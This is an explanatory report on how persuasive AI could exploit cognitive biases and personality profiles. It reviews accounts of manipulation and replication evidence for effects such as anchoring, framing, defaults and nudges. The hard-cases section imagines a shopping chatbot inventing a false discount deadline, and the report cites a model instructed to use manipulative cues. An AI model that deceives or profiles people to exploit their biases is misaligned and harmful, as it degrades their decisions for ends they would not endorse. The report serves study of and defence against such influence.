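# How persuasive AI could exploit cognitive biases and personality profiles

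## Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe or do by communicating with them. Most of it now runs on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a given text. A chatbot is a language model that replies to what a person types or says. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or placing an order.

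Psychologists have spent decades cataloguing cognitive biases, which are systematic ways human judgment departs from a stated standard of good reasoning, and measuring traits, which are lasting tendencies such as extraversion. A system that talks with people could exploit a bias that nearly everybody shares. It could also build a profile of one person (the traits, values and other attributes it holds or infers about them) and choose the words most likely to persuade that person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why conversation with an AI brings new risks: the system can adjust its approach after every reply, it can influence a person over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the conversation.

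Whether such influence deserves the name "manipulation", or is just persuasion that happens to work, depends on definitions that philosophers still dispute.

### The terms

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. The word is neutral and applies both to a doctor who cites trial results and to a con artist. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning.

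El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, and does so in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The last condition matters because knowledge of human error can also be used to help people reason, as when a leaflet prints "3 in 100" because readers misjudge percentages. In practice, most messages mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. The same paper gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

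Deception means causing false beliefs. It is one way to manipulate people, but they can also be manipulated with only true statements. Coercion instead changes a person's options. A robber's victim reasons well and concludes that handing over the wallet is best. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, is a deliberate and subtle influence, short of coercion, that aims to get people to choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. Some nudges overlap with manipulation because, like the fruit placement, they work whether or not the person thinks about the choice. A calorie label, by contrast, gives the customer something to think about.

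The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It adds that using another's weakness is not always wrong, as when a chess player attacks a gap in the opponent's defence. For persuasion, it is more useful to define exploitation narrowly, as the use of a known weakness in someone's judgment for an end they would not endorse. Exploitation in this sense and manipulation can each occur without the other. A friend who plays on your vanity to get you to the dentist may be manipulating you, but is not exploiting you, because you share the end. A firm that offers free trials to forgetful customers, and counts on them to forget the cancellation date, exploits a weakness with hardly any persuasion.

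### Four accounts of manipulation

The simplest definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the problems with this definition. Read literally, it excludes flattery, exaggeration and guilt trips, which all work through the target's deliberation. If "bypassing reason" covers any non-rational influence, the definition includes far too much, such as graphic warnings about texting while driving, appeals to the Golden Rule, and wearing a clean shirt to a job interview. One could count emotions as reasons, but would then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was the original question.

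Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition suits the exploitation of cognitive biases, since people rarely notice that the wording of a question has swayed them. Nagging and peer pressure don't fit it well because the target can hardly miss them. A defender can accept that the definition excludes many things people ordinarily call manipulation, and argue that a person who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has still made a decision, though for a bad reason.

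Robert Noggle's approach, first published in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A guilt trip therefore counts as manipulation even when done openly, provided the guilt is out of proportion. Philosophers who like this approach disagree about whose standard applies. Noggle's 1996 account relied on the influencer's own view of what is faulty, while others, including Jason Hanna, rely on what is actually faulty. The disagreement matters more for machines than for people because it is unclear what a language model regards as faulty, or whether it has views at all.

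Finally, some manipulation takes the form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course, and takes it to keep the peace. Nobody has tricked her, and refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly hard, so the case falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Most writers who count such pressure as manipulation count trickery as well.

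Robert Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) tries to unite trickery and pressure, two seemingly dissimilar forms of manipulation, in what he calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind. Pressure, on his view, works only when the target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is the weak part of this account. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging and buys a phone because a quiet evening is worth the price has made no obvious mistake, yet the nagging still seems manipulative. Shlomo Cohen, in a book of the same year, abandons necessary and sufficient conditions and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary.

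A definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs reason covers most hidden influence and most induced mistakes. It covers pressure only when the pressure clouds judgment, so it excludes a threat to sulk if the target can still think clearly. That exclusion may weaken a theory of everyday manipulation, but it matters little for a report on cognitive biases and personality profiles.

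### Three hard cases

A doctor who favours surgery for lung cancer could give the patient survival rates and leave out death rates. Carleton College's teaching page *Options for treating a cancer* describes the same outcomes in two ways. In one, 90 of 100 people live through surgery and the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. In the other, 10 die during surgery or the post-operative period, 32 have died within a year and 66 within five. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive when they were given the probability of living instead of the probability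 of dying.

Whether the doctor manipulates the patient by saying "90 live" instead of "10 die" depends on the account of manipulation. He doesn't literally bypass her reason, since she deliberates over true numbers, and nobody is pressuring her. On the hidden-influence account, he manipulates her if he chooses the wording to steer her, because she doesn't know that the opposite wording might have led her to a different decision. On Noggle's account, it depends on which wording leaves her with the more accurate impression. If "10 die" causes dread out of proportion to the risk, "90 live" corrects her judgment rather than corrupting it.

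Doctors have to use some wording, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives a good reason why this does not excuse manipulative wording. Passengers on a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Giving both figures removes much of the problem, though one of them still has to come first.

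A company that sells burglar alarms might work out which readers are prone to worry and send only them an advert that opens with accurate local burglary figures. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define an appeal to fear as stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones, and the advert does neither. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation by itself; giving someone with a history of burnout the reasons for a break that apply to them is good advice. But they add that personalisation makes manipulative strategies more effective, and give the example of fearmongering aimed at an anxious person.

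Whether the advert is manipulative therefore depends on the fear it produces. If the reader ends up about as worried as burglary in her street warrants, she has learned something. If accurate figures set off a fear far beyond the risk, and the company chose her because they would, then her state of mind is faulty even though every sentence is true. The hidden-influence account also applies here, because she knows that an advert is an advert but not that she got it because of her anxiety. There is no pressure in the sense of a penalty for refusing. Of the three cases, this is the one that personality profiles would make easy to produce at scale. Reviewers would struggle to police it by reading messages, because the text contains no lies or threats and the manipulation, if there is any, lies in how text is matched to reader.

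In the last case, a chatbot on a shopping site tells a hesitant customer that the discount ends at midnight, when no such deadline exists. Akbulut and colleagues list this kind of false urgency as a manipulative cue (a recognisable manipulative move in a message). The case counts as manipulation on three of the four accounts, because the customer acquires a false belief, feels pressed for time, and cannot tell that the deadline is invented. The exception is the literal version of bypassing reason, since the customer may reason soundly from the false premise.

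Suppose nobody told the chatbot to lie. Its operator asked for more sales, and an automatic process tried many phrasings and kept the ones that increased sales, including invented deadlines. If manipulation requires a manipulator who intends to lead someone astray, then perhaps nobody manipulated the customer, which is hard to accept. Philosophers can drop the requirement of intent, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which you influence someone without caring whether your method shows them any reason to do what you want. Others trace the fault to a designer who took too little care. Defining manipulation by how the influence works on the person avoids the puzzle, because the customer's reasoning suffers in the same way whatever the chatbot intended. The designer's care or carelessness still matters to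 the separate question of blame.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that people often conflate when discussing persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is damage to the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, caused by the persuader's methods.

Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. An AI system may give someone excellent reasons for a healthier diet, and the person may then develop an eating disorder. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Manipulation can also cause process harm without outcome harm. In the cancer example, 34 of 100 surgery patients are alive after five years, compared with 22 of 100 radiation patients, so a patient whom the doctor steers towards surgery may well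 do better. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but that it causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests.

Not everyone accepts that the process of manipulation is always harmful in itself. Sarah Buss has argued that manipulation leaves its targets making their own choices, and that much of it, in courtship for example, is benign and even valuable. Manipulation also seems to support autonomy in some cases. For example, a friend might use a manipulative tactic to hold a woman to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to return. Many people would approve, but would still think it better if the friend had found an honest way to do it. That remaining regret is the best evidence that the process matters morally in itself, though it rests only on intuition.

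*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers a second objection to manipulation, which does not depend on dignity. Manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider, who usually knows less about that life. This objection still applies to a system with a detailed profile of someone, because knowing which appeal will work on them is different from knowing what is good for them, and a seller has reason to learn only which appeal will work.

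Process harm and outcome harm also have to be measured differently. Researchers can look for process harm by counting manipulative cues in a system's text before its public release. Measuring outcome harm requires human participants, and because seriously harming them would be unethical, experiments use mild proxies, such as a changed rating or a small sum of money given up.

### The argument in five premises

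The worry that AI systems could exploit biases and profiles comes down to an argument:

1. Some cognitive biases shift people's choices reliably.
2. People differ measurably in what sways them.
3. An AI system can learn those differences.
4. A message fitted to the person beats the best general message.
5. Influence gained in this way subverts the person's judgment.

If all five hold, a system that learns about the person it is interacting with can exploit that person more effectively than a system that treats everyone alike.

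Each premise needs different evidence. To test whether biases reliably shift choices, many laboratories repeat the same experiment on large samples, randomly assigning people to, say, the survival or the mortality wording. These replications measure an average effect, which does not show how individuals differ. To show that people differ in susceptibility (how strongly a particular person responds to a given bias or technique), researchers have to test the same people more than once, because someone who falls for a frame one day and resists it another has no stable weakness that anyone could learn.

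To test whether a system can learn how people differ, researchers have it predict a trait or susceptibility from what a person writes, then compare the prediction with a questionnaire or, better, with how the person then behaves. Testing whether fitted messages are more persuasive depends on the comparison group. Many studies of psychological matching, which means tailoring a message to a trait, value or motive, compare a matched message with a mismatched one. If the matched message is more persuasive, that may only show that a poor fit weakens a message. To support the claim, the matched message must beat the strongest message that the same persuader could have sent to everyone.

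No effect size can establish the last premise, since good arguments also change minds. The evidence has to concern how the influence works, and what to look for depends on the account of manipulation. If manipulation is hidden influence, researchers can tell people how and why someone chose the message for them, then see whether the effect persists. If it is an induced mistake, they can test whether people form false beliefs, or fears out of proportion to the risk. If it is pressure, they can ask whether people complied while still thinking that complying was the worse option.

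The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If matching adds nothing, a chatbot could still exploit a bias that everybody has, without a profile. If matching works by showing people the true facts most relevant to them, the fifth premise fails and the result is closer to good advice.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of persuasion report their results in several units. The simplest is the percentage point (pp), which measures a shift on a 0 to 100 scale or in a share of people. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 pp, or 10% of its starting level.

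In an investment task that Akbulut and colleagues ran, 316 of 644 people (49%) markedly strengthened their existing preference after talking with a model instructed to use manipulative cues, compared with 99 of 588 (17%) who read static information cards. The gap is 32 percentage points. The odds, meaning the number of people who did this divided by the number who did not, are 0.96 (316 to 328) for the first group and 0.20 (99 to 489) for the second, which gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates how precise the estimate is, runs from 3.65 to 6.21. People who talked with the model were about 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their preference, not nearly five times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than shares. The change in share also depends on the starting point. An odds ratio of 2 raises a share of 50% to 67%, but a share of 5% to only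 9.5%.

The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If a message raises average support from 50 to 55 on a 0 to 100 scale, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the message would show more support than a random person who did not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

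A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. If anxiety and response to fear appeals correlate at 0.3, and scores are again bell-shaped, about 60 of every 100 people in the more anxious half would also be in the more responsive half, compared with 50 by chance. An advertiser with a million recipients could profit from that difference, but it is a poor basis for judging any one person.

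Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.64, individual scores typically miss the person's true level by about 6 points. This noise also shrinks correlations. If two things truly correlate at 0.5, and the measure of each has a reliability of 0.64, the expected correlation in the data is 0.32. A reliable measure can still lack validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy are consistent but inaccurate.

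## Which cognitive biases hold up

A persuader who wants to exploit a bias needs one that works on most people most of the time. Psychology textbooks describe dozens of candidates, but since about 2011 researchers have repeated many of the field's best-known experiments and found that a good share of the effects were tiny or absent.

Much of the trouble comes from publication bias, which leaves many studies that find no effect unpublished. Journals have long favoured statistically significant results, meaning results that would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. A small study can reach significance only if its measured effect is large, so a literature of small significant studies exaggerates effects even when everyone involved is honest.

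Replication projects fix their methods in advance and report the results whatever they are. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014), known as Many Labs 1, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and 10 replicated consistently. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello et al., 2018) tested 28 findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the median effect size was d = 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

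Neither team picked its effects at random, so we can't use these success rates to estimate how much of psychology is sound. A persuader would find it more useful that the size of an effect depended heavily on which effect was tested and hardly at all on where. In Many Labs 1, the effect being tested accounted for about 75% of the variation in effect sizes, and the sample for about 0.5%. A technique that works on students in Florida will therefore probably work on web volunteers in Poland.

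### Anchoring and framing

Anchoring is the tendency of a number to pull later estimates toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later argued that asking "could it be 65%?" brings to mind reasons why the answer might be high.

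Anchoring produced the largest effects in Many Labs 1. They ranged from a d of 1.17, for the distance between San Francisco and New York, to 2.42, for the number of babies born per day in the United States, and all 36 samples showed the effect on all four questions. These figures probably overstate the bias, because the researchers presented the anchors as true limits, for instance that the distance is more than 1,500 miles or that it is less than 6,000, and a person with no idea of the answer could reasonably take a hint from them. The effect also looks more modest when money is involved. Lunan Li, Zacharias Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) pooled experiments on what people would pay for goods, or accept for them, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

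A number doesn't seem to work as an anchor just because it is nearby. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected a new phone to make a larger share of its sales in the United States if it was called P97 (58%) than if it was called P17 (52%). Many Labs 2 repeated the study with 6,826 people and found almost no difference (49.9% and 49.0%, d = 0.04). So a seller can't anchor buyers just by scattering large numbers around a page. An opening price is a much better anchor because the buyer has to consider it as a possible price.

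Framing changes people's choices by putting the same facts in different words, such as giving survival rather than mortality figures for lung cancer surgery. In the standard experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people about a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both groups had the same options, but most people in the first group took the certain option and most in the second gambled.

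Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* defends fuzzy-trace theory, in which the effect arises because people reduce the first pair of options to their gist, "some live" or "maybe nobody lives", and prefer the former. The two theories are hard to test against each other because they mostly predict the same choices.

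The gain-loss framing effect holds up well. Many Labs 1 found an effect size (d) of 0.60, about half the original study's 1.13, and the effect was significant in 86% of the samples. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025), a registered report whose plan was reviewed before data collection, found that 84% of people avoided the risk when the problem was described in terms of gains, compared with 56% when it was described in terms of losses. The effect is weaker when people see both versions, since some notice that the two are equivalent and try to answer consistently.

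Other kinds of framing are less dependable. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on an item. 68% said yes when the item cost $15, compared with 29% when it cost $125. Many Labs 2, with updated prices, found 49% and 32%. The 2025 registered report found 11% and 7%, which did not differ significantly. Perhaps $5 is now too little to justify a 20-minute trip, in which case the experiment had little chance of finding a framing effect.

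### Defaults and losses

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired in the year before the change. In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let car owners choose between cheaper insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with a full right. New Jersey's default was the limited right, and about 20% of drivers bought the full right instead. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, about 75% kept it.

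Several mechanisms probably contribute to the default effect. Switching takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, and once an option feels like theirs, giving it up feels like a loss. The broader tendency to stick with the current state of affairs is called status quo bias.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) estimates the effect of defaults at d = 0.62, close to the 0.68 it cites from an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies). Neither figure is corrected for publication bias. But the case for defaults doesn't rest on small laboratory studies, and selective publishing seems unlikely to have produced a 37-point jump in a company's payroll records.

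The most famous example comes from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who found that organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that register everyone by default than in countries where people have to sign up. Collins (2022) writes in *How big is the effect of a nudge?* that the study is typically misinterpreted. Registers in the default countries include everyone who hasn't objected, even people who have never thought about donation, and doctors in many of those countries still ask the family. The difference in transplants between the two groups of countries is far smaller than the difference in registrations.

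Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while people without one would pay $2.87. Economists express loss aversion as a coefficient. A person with a coefficient of 2 accepts a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could win them at least $200.

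Researchers dispute the size of the loss aversion coefficient. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalyzed the raw data from experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, fitted one model to all of them, and got 1.31. By that estimate, people would require a prize of $131, instead of $196, to accept a coin toss that could lose them $100. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018) go further and argue that inertia explains much of what researchers attribute to loss aversion. In their view, the owner of a mug keeps it because she has no reason to trade.

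Prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, has replicated very well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original questions, in local currency, to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts between them, with somewhat smaller effects. The contrasts include the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure thing) and the overweighting of small probabilities, which can help sell lottery tickets and insurance. But most of the questions involve only gains or only losses, so the replication doesn't settle how much more weight people give to losses than to gains.

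### Scarcity, other people and small favours

Scarcity makes things more attractive. Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole (1975) offered people a cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two, and those offered one from the jar of two rated it as more desirable. The usual explanations are that low stock suggests quality or popularity, and that people dislike losing the freedom to choose later. Most later studies ask people whether they would buy something, which is a poor substitute for observing actual purchases.

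In *What Works in E-commerce* (2017), Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones pooled 6,700 website experiments that measured what shoppers actually spent. Messages about low stock raised revenue per visitor by an average of 2.9%, messages about what other customers were buying by 2.3%, and countdown timers by 1.5%. Browne and Swarbrick Jones worked for Qubit, which sold such tools, so they had no obvious motive to report small numbers. A 2.9% rise matters to a large retailer, but it is a small effect, and it means that nearly all the visitors behaved as they would have anyway.

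Messages about other customers rely on social proof, the tendency to take other people's behaviour as evidence of what to do. Its effect can be strong face to face. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants went along about a third of the time when a group of actors unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Some doubted what they saw, and others didn't want to stand out. Social proof is weaker in writing. Mertens and colleagues describe Hunt Allcott's experiment with more than 600,000 American households, in which regular letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' reduced consumption by an average of 2%. The sample is large enough to leave little doubt that the effect is real but small.

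The classic evidence for authority bias is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's instructions to the end and gave what they believed were 450-volt shocks to a stranger. Ethics committees would not allow a full repetition now, so Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the stranger first demands to be let out. He found that 70% of people were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in a comparable version of Milgram's experiment. This suggests that obedience hasn't faded much, though it depends on a person of apparent authority who is in the room and keeps insisting.

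Attributing a message to a respected person has a much smaller effect. In Many Labs 1, people agreed more with a quotation when it was attributed to George Washington than when it was attributed to Osama bin Laden, but the effect size was only d = 0.32, and fewer than half of the samples showed a significant difference. Even that effect combines the influence of authority with that of liking.

The foot-in-the-door technique is to make a small request before a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. The standard explanation is commitment, meaning that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful and want to act consistently.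 When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the follow-up experiments in 1983, the effect was small, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the reverse. Money already spent can also act as a commitment. For example, people are more willing to sit through a freezing football match if they paid for the ticket. This sunk cost effect replicated in Many Labs 1 with a d of 0.27.

### Repetition, decoys and single victims

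People find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino called this the illusory truth effect in 1977, after asking students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether or not they were true. This is probably because repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth, which is normally a reasonable guess. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put the effect at a d of 0.39 to 0.49, depending on the comparison. Later experiments found the effect even in people who knew the right answer. It is one of the best supported effects on this list and one of the easiest to use, since the persuader only has to repeat the statement.

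The decoy effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. A decoy is an option that nobody is meant to choose, included to make another option look good by comparison. Dan Ariely offered students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: online only for $59, print only for $125, or print and online together for $125. Nobody chose print only, and 84% chose the combined subscription. When he removed the print-only option, 32% chose the combined subscription. The decoy works because the combined subscription is plainly better than print only, while neither is easy to compare with online only.

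In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce a decoy effect, of which 11 succeeded. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in the same year that the effect is common when the options are described in numbers, but tends to vanish when people can see pictures of the products or try them. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who discovered the effect, replied that it occurs only when buyers notice that one option beats the decoy and have no strong preference to begin with. Unlike holiday photographs, price lists for software and phone contracts meet those conditions fairly well.

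The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one named person than to a group. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) let people who had just earned $5 donate some of it to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. The usual explanation is that people feel sympathy for a single face but not for a statistic. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) pooled experiments on the effect and found a correlation of only 0.05. A large replication of the Rokia experiment by Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) found no difference, so the experiment no longer supports putting faces on charity posters, though charities may still be right to do so.

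### Social priming

Social priming is the idea that a cue people barely notice can change what they do next. If it worked, it would be the most alarming tool on the list. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", then walked more slowly down the corridor. Others reported that a picture of banknotes made people more supportive of the existing social system, and that a small American flag made them more conservative. The theory was that the cue activates an idea in memory, which then drives behaviour without the person's awareness.

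Few of these priming effects have replicated. Many Labs 1 found an effect size (d) of 0.03 for the flag (originally 0.50) and −0.02 for the banknotes (originally 0.80). Many Labs 2 tested whether calling people "consumers" rather than "individuals" makes them trust others less, and found a d of 0.12 (originally 0.87). Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, found signs of selective reporting throughout the research on money priming, and *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes a similar problem outside the laboratory. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, could not reproduce even the unsurprising finding that words about cooperation or competition influence how people play a simple game of trust, although they had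 a better chance of detecting it than the original researchers.

Social priming's failure to replicate matters for the ethics of persuasion as well as its technique, because social priming was psychology's closest example of influence that bypasses reason altogether. Most of the effects that do replicate involve information that people notice and think about, such as a price, a description or a preselected box.

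### The nudge dispute

Nudges use many of these effects in everyday settings, and the debate over whether they work is the field's best-documented case of publication bias. The debate began when Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies covering about 2.1 million people and estimated an average effect of d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. They noticed that the smallest studies reported the largest effects, a typical sign of publication bias, but judged the bias to be moderate.

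Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged publication bias in nudge research to be severe. They averaged the results of many statistical models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Some models assume that journals reject insignificant results, and others track how effects shrink as studies get more precise. The corrected average effect was 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. For nudges that only supply information, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. For nudges that restructure the choice, including defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence did not favour either a zero or a nonzero average effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*,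 used a different correction and got an average of −0.01.

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, criticize both sides and think the average is the wrong thing to argue about. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up some of the most extreme studies in the collection. The largest effect on food choices, a d of 3.08, came from a study in which people ate more pasta when a cafeteria served bigger portions of it. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers behind that study, told them that it contained no nudge. The smallest effect, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Averaging the two gives 1.42, which describes neither study. They also don't believe that every nudge in finance has an effect of exactly zero, as the correction by Maier and colleagues implies, because that category includes the insurance defaults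 in New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) criticises both corrections for assuming that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the observed effects are positive, so a symmetrical curve centred near zero can fit them only if researchers hid a great many negative results. But perhaps most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire, which would produce much the same pattern without hidden results. We can't tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

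That objection seems right. The same article emphasises instead that the positive effects still average 0.26 or 0.44 after correction, which is less impressive than it looks. Averages of about this size follow almost automatically from the standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 that the models estimate, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The result shows that nudges vary a great deal, but it doesn't help anyone who has to pick a nudge without knowing whether its effect will be positive.

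The cleanest evidence doesn't rely on statistical correction. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) draws on the results of every trial that two American government "nudge units" had run, including unpublished ones. It compares 126 of these trials, covering over 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up (of a vaccine or a savings plan, for example) by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 in the government trials.

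Sample size explains how such a gap can arise. The typical journal trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. A result in such a trial has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 1.4 points, chance has to add another 3. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being published. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people per group and could detect an effect of 0.8 points.

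In the version DellaVigna and Linos published in 2022, selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, because academics more often worked face to face while governments mostly sent letters and emails. Data Colada found that dropping one doubtful experiment lowers the journal average from 8.7 points to 6.4. In that experiment, telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones tripled the organic share of banana sales.

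Effects can exceed 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their comparison, and government units could rarely use them anyway. The figure also averages over all the versions in each trial, whereas an organisation can keep only the version that worked best. For a persuader who can test thousands of messages cheaply, how much the effects vary therefore matters more than their average.

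Combining meta-analyses has not settled how well nudges work. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, describe a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that gives an average d of 0.27. One correction for bias gives 0.29 and another gives 0.004. They also cite evidence that a nudge works about equally well whether or not people know about it, but works better when it favours something they already wanted. If that holds generally, telling people about a nudge will do little to protect them, and their own preferences will protect them rather more.

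### How the effects rank

The table ranks the effects by the strength of the evidence that they change judgments or behaviour, not by effect size. A small effect found in a huge field experiment can therefore rank above a larger one that appears in some studies but not others.

| Effect | Evidence | Best figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Strong | Retirement plan participation of 86% against 49% | The persuader must control how people make the choice |
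| Anchoring | Strong | d of 1.17 to 2.42 for factual estimates | More modest for prices; absent for incidental numbers |
| Gain and loss framing | Strong | d = 0.60 | Weaker when people see both versions |
| Illusory truth | Strong | d of 0.39 to 0.49 | Shifts belief slightly; less is known about behaviour |
| Loss aversion | Good | Coefficient of 1.31 to 1.96 | Disputes over its size and cause |
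| Social proof | Good | 2% less energy use; 2.3% more revenue per visitor | Small in writing |
| Authority | Good in person | 65% obeyed to the end; 70% in a partial replication | d of only 0.32 for a name on a message |
| Scarcity | Fair | 2.9% more revenue per visitor | Many studies measure only intentions |
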